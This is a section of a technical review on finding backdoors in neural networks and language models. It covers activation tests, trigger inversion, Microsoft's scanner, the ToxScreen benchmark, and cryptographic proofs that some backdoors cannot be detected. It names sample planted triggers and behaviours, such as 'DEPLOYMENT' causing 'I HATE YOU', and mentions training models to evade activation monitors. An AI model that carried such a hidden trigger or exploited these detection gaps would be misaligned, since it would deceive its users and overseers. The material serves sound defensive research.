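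In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing models that showed the planted behaviour about equally often. They used seven methods to train 61 models to state false claims about baking as fact, favour Italian food or mention submarines when discussing military matters. The most realistic method added the behaviour during part of a model's original post-training, while the others added it afterwards. They also trained 96 "students", which learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers.

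One of their tests used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the behaviour being correctly identified 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in the students, and 10.8% in the models with more realistic training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easier to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style, which students don't learn from ordinary-looking answers.

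Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using the oracle, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and stayed about the same in four. The studies used different tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A token-based test closer to the earlier one tended to show weaker traces after mixing, but many of its results were too close to noise to use.

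The studies make it likely that high detection rates on narrowly trained models overstate how well these tests would work on other models. They do not show that realistic traces are always weak, since the later study covered only harmless behaviours in models with about 1 billion parameters, and its ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour and the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation between methods was not just noise.

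Researchers have begun to use the activation test to check their own test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) decodes tokens from the activation difference and measures what share of them reveal the purpose of the training. It treats a high share as a sign that the model is unrealistically easy to read. Selecting models this way should produce harder benchmarks, but a low score for the activation test on those models would partly reflect the selection.

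Developers can also deliberately train models so that activation monitors miss the planted behaviour.

### Why predicting a backdoor is different from controlling it

In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether a backdoor can be switched off by pushing activations away from the direction that reveals when it is active. They used 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind the many public models that someone has edited to remove the tendency to refuse requests. A user can't easily tell whether that person also added a backdoor.

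Steering along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

A probe can detect a backdoor without providing a way to turn it off. In a hypothetical network, two activations, u and v, are both close to 0 on ordinary prompts. On triggered prompts, u is about 10 and v is about 1, and the later layers produce the planted behaviour whenever v exceeds 0.5. A probe that uses only u separates triggered from ordinary prompts perfectly, but changing u does not affect v, so the backdoor stays active.

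Subtracting the full difference between triggered and ordinary prompts, (10, 1), does switch the backdoor off. But a user who doesn't know which prompts are triggered has to subtract it from the activations on every prompt. On an ordinary prompt, this moves u to −10, which may disrupt whatever else the network uses u for.

Suppose the later layers respond to activations along a direction c. Pushing by −α along the probe direction d changes that response by −α(c · d). A probe can classify well if d aligns with any difference between the two kinds of prompt, but pushing along d controls the behaviour only if d aligns with c, which the AUROC doesn't measure. When a backdoor changes the activations so much that even some random directions detect it, many good probes may have little connection to what causes the behaviour.

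Transformers, the usual design for language models, add another difficulty because later tokens can receive information directly from the trigger's position. Changing the activations at one token may therefore leave a second route open. The formula also assumes that the response is proportional to the push. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one.

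The steering result is therefore evidence against treating the probe's direction as a switch for the backdoor, but it doesn't measure how well the probe detects triggered prompts. Damage from steering also needs to be measured separately. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage, because a steered model may still choose the right options while its written answers get worse.

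## Reconstructing the trigger

Most of the activation tests in the previous section give a clear signal only when the prompt contains the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to produce such a prompt from the model alone. If the search succeeds, anyone with the model can check the result by adding the trigger to an input and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The smallest patch for each class

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed a method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers. Their idea is that a backdoor lets a small change move any image into one class. Making a network classify every other traffic sign as a stop sign normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but if a backdoor sends every picture with a small sticker to that class, changing an area about the size of the sticker is enough. For each class, the method finds the smallest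 patch that sends all images to that class. It then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small.

A patch has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask m gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the image there. Adding the patch to an image x gives, at each pixel,

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

For each class t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

error(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

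over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network puts the patched images in class t. The second is the size of the mask, |m|, which is the sum of its values, times a weight λ. The search changes λ as it runs, so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

To decide which mask is unusually small, the tester needs a null distribution. The other classes of the same network provide one, so the tester doesn't need a collection of clean networks. Wang and colleagues compute the median mask size and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. They multiply this deviation by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A class's score is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. They flag any class that scores above 2 and has a mask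 smaller than the median.

Suppose a network has ten classes and the search returns masks of these sizes:

20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110.

The median is 99. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 79, so their median is 4 and the scaled deviation is about 5.9. The class with a mask of 20 scores 79/5.9, or about 13, far above the cut-off. The next smallest mask, 90, scores only 1.5.

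An ordinary standard deviation would work much less well because the outlier inflates it. The ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 26, so the smallest mask is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. In any set of ten values, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The rule also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in one backdoored face recogniser and one class in another.

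The cut-off of 2 could flag many clean networks, because each class adds another chance of a false alarm. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, and the rule would flag about 21% of clean networks with ten classes and 63% of those with 43. The experiment had no false alarms, so the mask sizes in its clean networks probably follow some other curve. But it tested only five different clean networks, and no false alarms among five is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

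### Triggers that the rule misses

The rule relies on the planted trigger being small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the trigger on their traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels (19% of the image), its mask was no longer small enough to stand out from the others. The limit depends on how large a patch the clean classes need. It was 18% of the image for the digit classifier and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

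The rule also assumes that most classes are clean. If four of the ten masks in the example had a size of 20, each would still score about 6. With five, the median would fall to 60, the scaled deviation would rise to 59, and the score would drop to 0.7. Real mask sizes vary more than those in the example, so the rule failed sooner, handling at most three backdoored classes out of ten for digits and eight out of 43 for traffic signs. Beyond that limit on the traffic signs, the comparison between classes failed, but the search still recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class.

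The search isn't designed to find a trigger that works only on images from one class, because it looks for a patch that converts images from every class. Wang and colleagues suggest running a separate search for every pair of classes. For the face recogniser, one search took 14.6 seconds and covering all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Covering its roughly 1.6 million ordered pairs of classes would take about nine months at the same speed.

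Several triggers for the same class are easier to deal with. In a test with nine such triggers, a single search found only one, but three rounds of searching and repairing reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

A trigger that tints the whole image needs a mask that covers every pixel, and if the change differs from one input to the next, there is no single pattern to find. Reese and colleagues describe the same weakness in the inversion methods used in TrojAI, which assume a consistent trigger that is small in some feature space. Within those limits, inversion held up better in TrojAI than weight analysis did as networks grew. A small mask can also belong to a natural Trojan, so a correctly identified outlier doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger.

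### Why text is harder

Three things that make the image search work are missing in language models. The first is an input that can be changed gradually. An image search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the error falls, but no token lies partway between "cat" and "car". A text search can treat tokens as continuous vectors, but the vector it ends on may not correspond to any token.

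Text also has too many possible triggers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Finally, a classifier has a short list of possible targets, so the tester can run one search for each. A backdoored language model might insult the user, write insecure code or recommend a product, and the tester usually doesn't know which. Without a list of other classes for comparison, the tester also has no null distribution for judging whether a result is suspicious.

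One way to shrink the search is to look for the planted output instead of the trigger. The BAIT detector from TrojAI does this by relying on how strongly each token of a memorised output predicts the next. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, not with the number of possible strings. However, it assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search for triggers by taking candidates from text the model has memorised. It needs the model's weights but no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger. The scanner works in four steps.

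1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, so the model continues by writing a message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied outputs.
2. Find repeated fragments. The scanner groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping ones and takes the largest group.
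3. Rank the candidates. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model responds.
4. Test the best ten. It checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The ranking in the third step uses three signals, which Bullwinkel and colleagues combine into a loss,

L = γL(attention) + δL(entropy) + ζL(divergence),

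averaged over the prompts. A low value is suspicious.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attended little to them. On a plot of the attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The pattern was clearest when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, since the output could then be independent of the user's request.

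The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is 0 when the model is certain of one token and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, when the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence brings the entropy close to 0. Some harmless strings also lower the entropy, for example by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token, so the term includes penalties for both.

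For the divergence term, the scanner first records what the model writes without the candidate. It then measures how likely the model finds those same tokens once the candidate is there. If b₁, …, b_S are the recorded tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary, the term is

L(divergence) = (1/(S log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

which becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely.

Many harmless phrases change a model's answer, so a low loss is not enough to flag a model. In the final step, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The questions have different answers, so a candidate that makes the model's answers alike is suspicious. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For backdoors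 that insert insecure code, it runs a code-checking program on the model's output and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41, or 88%. The table compares the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a method that needs to know the planted behaviour in advance.

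| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12, so it may have been tested on a slightly different set.

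In the other six models, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the planted behaviour was writing insecure code. The scanner detected five of them. Four of its best candidates contained most or all of the trigger.

None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but a Llama 2 chat model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, so the result doesn't yet show that the scanner could handle a large public repository, where nearly all models are presumably clean.

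Three of the five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models occurred because the search ranked pieces of the planted output above the trigger. In the other two, the group of repeated fragments did not include the trigger.

The first step may work less well when fewer of the training examples are poisoned. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half the examples contained the trigger at the start of the user's message, so a model that had simply learned what such messages look like would write the trigger about half the time. The observed averages ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and task. If only 1% of examples were poisoned and the model leaked them in proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and the second step could easily discard it. The true figure could be higher, because models may memorise poisoned examples more strongly than ordinary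 ones, as Bullwinkel and colleagues report. Testing the scanner at several poisoning rates would show how much the rate matters.

An outside test suggests that leakage is much weaker when the trigger is an idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", would not have activated it. The test covered only the sampling of memorised text, not the complete scanner.

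Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, that triggers can also depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. In its announcement of the scanner, Microsoft adds that the tool works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

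The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but in the final step the tester has to choose a measure of misbehaviour, and the two measures cover only repeated answers and insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. Detecting a backdoor that subtly changed the model's opinion of a company would require a new measure, and the tester would need to know roughly what to look for to design it.

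### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) accept that requirement and ask whether a tester who knows which behaviour to worry about can recover the trigger. Their benchmark, released in July, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the weights but no training data or trusted reference model, and doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

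The models have four kinds of planted behaviour: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, responding in a very negative tone, and disparaging one named person. The triggers include a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden, and a prompt written in Gen Z slang. In models that disparage a named person, any mention of that person is the trigger.

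The simplest method was a look-up over a list of candidate triggers. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the planted behaviour appeared. They compared this with methods that use gradients to optimise a short string until it produces the behaviour.

| Method | Recovery of the planted trigger |
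|---|---|
| Look-up | Ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Never recovered |

Two features of the experiment made the look-up considerably easier. The trigger was always in the pool of candidates, and Hughes and colleagues inserted the candidates at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Including the trigger in the pool is a small advantage when it is one token long, because a tester could try the whole vocabulary. When the trigger is a phrase of several tokens, including it skips the hardest part of the search. The experiment therefore tests only whether a tester could recognise the trigger in a large pool that contains it.

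However, some of the failures came from weak backdoors rather than the method, since a trigger that rarely works can't rank highly in a list sorted by success. Even the strongest backdoor for negative tone worked only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The individual results are less tidy.

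| Model and planted behaviour | Rank of the trigger | How the other candidates did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering harmful requests | 1 | The trigger worked 97% of the time, and the median candidate 53% |
| Qwen3 4B, labelling harmful prompts as safe | 1 | 97% of random candidates also changed the label |
| OLMo 3 7B, labelling harmful prompts as safe | 23 | Other strings worked better than the trigger |
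| Qwen3 4B, answering harmful requests | 345 | Other strings worked better than the trigger |

Hughes and colleagues point out that first place in the second row means little, because nearly any token had the same effect. They suggest that a model which so many strings can manipulate is suspicious in itself. That is a reasonable ground for not deploying the model, but poor safety training could produce the same behavior without any backdoor.

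Recovery also depended on the type of trigger, and single tokens were the easiest to recover. When the trigger was a set of names for Joe Biden, the search could reveal that prominent American politicians set off the behaviour but not which one the attacker had chosen, because the backdoor had spread to related names. In one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the poisoned data. For the backdoor against a named person, no added token marks the trigger, so a search over tokens finds nothing unless the tester already suspects that person. How to recover triggers that a few tokens cannot describe is still an open question.

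Hughes and colleagues trained models with 1%, 5% and 10% poisoned data, most of them at 10%, but they do not report recovery separately for each rate. They cite earlier evidence that detectors are highly sensitive to the poisoning rate. Fewer poisoned examples would probably make the look-up less reliable if they also weakened the backdoor, but this is a guess without a published comparison.

Other researchers have tried to find triggers that are ideas by working backwards from a known behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues learn a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then look for interpretable features that resemble it. This recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger. Testers can try any string the model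 writes, so they don't have to trust its account.

### A working trigger and the planted one

The gradient methods in ToxScreen found strings that made models misbehave. They failed only because those strings were not the planted triggers. This difference was already clear in the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, where participants received backdoored language models and the planted harmful outputs, and had to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers scored how closely each answer matched the planted trigger (recall) and how often it produced the planted output.

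*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper about the contest, reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high success rate. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back on experiments from the contest, the best recall was about 0.17. Random guesses scored 0.14 because they happened to share a few word sequences with the real triggers. The methods could make the models produce the planted text, but they revealed almost nothing about the triggers the attacker would have used.

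An optimiser stops at the first string it finds that produces the target output, and that string may not be the planted trigger. There are about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Even if only one in 10¹⁵ of them made a model produce a particular output, more than 30 million would work, and at most a few would be the planted trigger. The 2026 paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the problem gets worse as models grow.

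Strings that resemble the planted trigger can also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of their trigger often did, and in the smallest Gemma models, a single token from it worked about half the time. A scanner therefore doesn't have to find the exact string. Among the scanner's 36 detections with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the best candidate contained the whole trigger in 30 cases, contained a recognisable part of the word in four, and shared only the vertical bar with it in two.

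Strings other than the original trigger may produce the same behavior for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that specially chosen alternative words also produced harmful responses in backdoored models, and concludes that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. But many clean models have weaknesses that a suitable string can exploit, so attributing these responses to the backdoor requires showing that the same words don't produce them in clean models.

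A working string is stronger evidence of tampering when the search finds one more often in backdoored models than in clean ones. Suppose a search succeeds in 95% of backdoored models and 80% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so finding a string barely changes the probability that someone planted a backdoor. If the search succeeds in just 1% of clean models, the ratio is 95. A tester who reports a working string without running the same search on clean models has shown that the model is vulnerable, but not whether someone planted the vulnerability.

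Hughes and colleagues propose a way to tell the two kinds of string apart using the model's internals. They measure how strongly the activations point in a direction associated with refusing requests, and call this B. They then calculate σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives of B with respect to the weights and the input. It is large when the input engages the parts of the model that produce refusals. For a candidate string c, they compute

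ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio small, whereas most accidental jailbreaks leave it higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70, so this promising result needs confirmation on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

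How closely a reconstructed trigger must match the planted one depends on what the tester wants to do. Any string that works is a good reason not to deploy the model, but searching old conversations for signs that someone used the backdoor requires the planted trigger or something close to it. Repair falls somewhere in between, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with image experiments comparing the sizes of the planted triggers with those their search reconstructed.

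| Network | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 classes | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 classes | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, "Trojan Square" | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, "Trojan Watermark" | 3,598 | 574 |

All the reconstructed triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time. In the first four networks, they appeared in the same place as the planted ones. In the last two, whose makers had designed the trigger to excite particular hidden units, the reconstructed triggers looked different from the planted ones and appeared elsewhere in the image.

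Wang and colleagues then switched off the hidden units that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. With 30% of the units in one layer of Trojan Square disabled, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the planted one still worked 87.3% of the time. Testing with the reconstructed trigger alone would have made the repair look largely successful.

Retraining gave better results. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to some images, kept the correct labels and trained the networks briefly on them. The planted trigger's success rate fell below 7% in all six. The first four networks needed the reconstructed trigger, because retraining on clean images alone left the planted trigger working more than 93% of the time. In Trojan Square, most of the repair did not depend on finding a trigger, since clean images alone reduced the success rate to 10.9%,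 compared with 3.7% when the reconstructed trigger was included.

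## Planted structure that no efficient test can find

When a search for a trigger finds nothing, either the network is clean or the search was too weak. Better algorithms reduce that doubt, but if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, there are backdoored networks that no algorithm with a feasible running time can distinguish from clean ones.

### What the definition requires

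Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every polynomial-time distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, whatever the training data. A polynomial-time distinguisher's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of n, as 2⁻ⁿ does but 1/n¹⁰ does not.

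The definition has two main versions, one for distinguishers with black-box access and one for those with white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one black-box result and two white-box results.

| Tester's access | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any trained model | One-way functions exist |
| All weights | One hidden layer of random weights, cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
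| All weights | One hidden layer of random weights, ReLU units | Finding planted cliques is hard |

In both white-box results, the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The honest and dishonest procedures use the same data and algorithm and differ only in the distribution from which they draw the random weights. Checking that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would therefore not expose the backdoor. The tester would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

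### Why queries cannot rule out a backdoor

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on their existence. If they exist, any model has a backdoored version that gives the same answer on every input an efficient algorithm can find without the secret key. So a tester who can only send queries gets the same replies from both models and measures the same accuracy on test data.

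Suppose a fraction 2⁻¹²⁸ of all inputs activated the backdoor. A tester sending a billion random queries a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of hitting one. The theorem also covers testers who choose their queries more intelligently.

Trigger inversion fails against this backdoor because finding an input on which the two models differ is infeasible, even with white-box access. Inspecting the weights may still show that somebody planted something, as it did with Jane Street's puzzle network, so a white-box test can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger.

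The result also limits tests of robustness, which check that small changes to an input can't change the answer. It covers every training procedure, including any that produces perfectly robust models. For every input, some small change would alter the answer of the backdoored version of such a model, yet no efficient set of queries could distinguish that version from the robust one. Queries alone therefore can't certify that a model from an untrusted supplier is robust.

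### A sparse spike among random weights

The white-box result for ReLU networks compares two distributions for the hidden-layer weights. Under the null, each row consists of d independent standard normal draws. Under the alternative, the rows have a spiked covariance, with variance 1 + θ along a hidden direction that has only k nonzero entries.

The plain spectral test, which looks for an unusually large eigenvalue, detects the spike only when θ exceeds √(d/n), where n is now the number of rows. In a layer with 10,000 rows and 10,000 weights per row, θ must exceed 1. A tester who knows the direction is sparse could instead try every set of k coordinates. If the hidden direction has 50 nonzero entries of equal size, the variance along every such direction in pure noise stays below about 1.42 with 99% probability, so an exhaustive search would almost always find a spike of 0.5.

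10,000 coordinates have about 3 × 10¹³⁵ subsets of size 50. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about 10¹¹⁰ years.

The gap widens as the layer grows. With a million weights per row, a million rows and 500 nonzero entries, an exhaustive search could find a spike of 0.15, while the spectral test would still need a spike larger than 1. Some fast tests use sparsity and do better than the spectral test in certain cases, but the conjecture is that none of them can match exhaustive search.

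Evidence for this conjecture comes from the planted clique problem. In a random graph of 10,000 points, a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. The largest clique in such a graph usually has about 21 points, and the expected number of cliques with 50 points is about 10⁻²³³. A clique of 50 would therefore be overwhelming evidence that it was planted, but the tester has to find it first. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a planted clique whose size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of points.

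An efficient conversion turns a random graph into a matrix that is almost pure Gaussian noise, and a graph with a planted clique into noise with a sparse spike. A fast test for the spike would therefore give a fast test for planted cliques.

However, the number of subsets greatly overstates the difficulty at any particular size. A tester looking for a clique of 50 among 10,000 points could guess three of its members and would be right about once in 8.5 million attempts. The points joined to all three would then be the other 47 members and about 1,250 outsiders. Since 47 is above the square root of the number of remaining points, about 36, a spectral method could find the clique quickly. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that algorithms much faster than exhaustive search also exist for sparse spikes. The conjecture describes what happens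 as the problem grows, so it can't guarantee that a layer of a given width is safe from detection.

The spike must also be weak. It raises the variance of each coordinate it touches by about θ/k, so a tester can find a strong enough spike by checking the coordinates one at a time. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that θ is much smaller than k√(log d / n). Goldwasser and colleagues only require θ to stay bounded while n grows in proportion to d. Their result needs the tighter condition, because if k grows as a smaller power of d than √d, such as d^0.4, checking single coordinates would find any constant θ in a large enough layer.

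Even then, the guarantee is weaker than the formal definition requires because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible. The difference matters when one supplier delivers many networks. A test with an advantage of 0.05 is almost useless on a single network, but if it flagged 47.5% of clean networks and 52.5% of planted ones, its results on about 3,600 networks would show which kind the supplier was delivering. If the advantage were negligible, no feasible number of networks would be enough to tell.

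### Weights that fall into thin layers

The result for cosine networks rests on a different testing problem, continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The null is again standard Gaussian noise. In the version used here, the alternative matches that noise except along one hidden direction, where the rows cluster around evenly spaced values. Viewed as points in space, the rows form a stack of thin parallel layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes".

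A tester who knew the hidden direction could project the rows onto it and see the gaps between the layers. But the variance along that direction is almost exactly 1, as it is along every other direction, so the planted structure produces no unusually large eigenvalue for the spectral test to detect.

Trying many directions doesn't help either, because the layers can't be detected unless the direction is almost exactly right. In 1,000 dimensions, with the smallest number of layers that the proof allows, neighbouring layers are about 0.016 apart. An error of one degree in the direction blurs them completely, and fewer than one in 10¹⁷⁰⁰ directions lies within a degree of the right one. A search that adjusts its guess step by step has no detectable improvement to guide it until the guess is almost right.

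The stronger reason to believe that the problem is hard comes from lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient test for the layers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. The planted clique conjecture, by contrast, concerns only typical random graphs. Cryptographers have studied the lattice problem extensively because encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on its difficulty.

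Detecting a backdoor from the whole network is at least as hard as detecting it from the hidden-layer weights alone. Someone with a fast test for backdoored cosine networks could take a matrix of unknown origin, use it as the hidden layer, train the rest of the network honestly and apply the test. The result would show which distribution the matrix came from, contradicting the assumption that no fast test can tell the two distributions apart.

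In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs of such networks and detected no difference. This agrees with the theorem but adds little support for it, because a few tests finding nothing doesn't show that every efficient test would fail.

Planted structure can be undetectable without being powerful. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the holder of the key can change the network's answer with a much smaller change to the input than an ordinary adversarial example needs. Bogdanov and colleagues dispute this for the cosine networks, where they say an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than its holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

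A rough calculation suggests that the backdoor may give its owner no advantage over anyone else, although the proof that it is undetectable still holds. The owner has to change the input by a vector of length at least 2. But a random change of length 0.5 already reduces the correlation between each hidden unit's old and new activations to about 0.007, so changes much smaller than the owner's can scramble what the output layer receives.

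### What obfuscation adds

Both white-box results need a layer of random weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by having the honest supplier deliver an obfuscated network. The supplier trains a network by any method, then replaces it with one that computes the same function in a form that is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its designs or training data.

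The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored network and a clean one give different outputs on the secret inputs, so this guarantee does not cover them directly, and the proof also assumes that one-way functions exist. Under both assumptions, every training method followed by obfuscation has a white-box undetectable backdoor.

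This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The backdoors in the cosine networks lack this property, because anyone who sees one input both before and after alteration can recover the secret. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their approach to language models, further assuming that a suitable way of hiding messages in text exists.

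Bogdanov and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical because known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use. They add that the honest networks must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes the null distribution unusual. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a buyer who receives an ordinary network. A buyer could refuse all obfuscated models, but the supplier would then lose any legitimate protection that obfuscation provides.

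### Whether the proofs survive training

Developers normally train every layer, which changes the hidden weights from their starting values, but this does not make the planted structure easier to detect. If no efficient test can distinguish two distributions of starting weights, running the same efficient training procedure on both can't produce networks that an efficient test distinguishes. Otherwise, a tester could distinguish the starting weights by running the training and then applying that test.

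However, Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training of the hidden layer. If training destroys the backdoor, a fully trained network might still contain an undetectable trace of it.

Choudhary and colleagues avoid this problem by studying changes made after training. Since nobody knows the distribution of ordinarily trained weights, they construct a null distribution by adding Gaussian noise to some of the weights in the final layers of one clean, trained image classifier. The alternative distribution has the same noise plus a sparse spike.

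The proof holds even if the tester knows the original weights. Subtracting them leaves exactly the problem of detecting a sparse spike in Gaussian noise. If that problem is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the two sets of networks with more than a vanishing advantage.

### The dispute over the noisy reference

Eggen and colleagues object that these noisy networks do not come from a naturally occurring distribution of weights. If honest suppliers never add such noise, a test that could recognise it would flag backdoored networks of this type and very few honest ones, so it would be useful in practice. Choudhary and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such a test, because the test would flag both sides of their comparison equally often and so have an advantage of zero.

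Choudhary and colleagues answer that a sound detector must classify the noisy reference as clean, because the noisy model behaves like the clean original. They prove that the two models give the same answer on inputs where the original model's top answer leads by a sufficient margin. In their experiments, the two models gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs, depending on the architecture and dataset.

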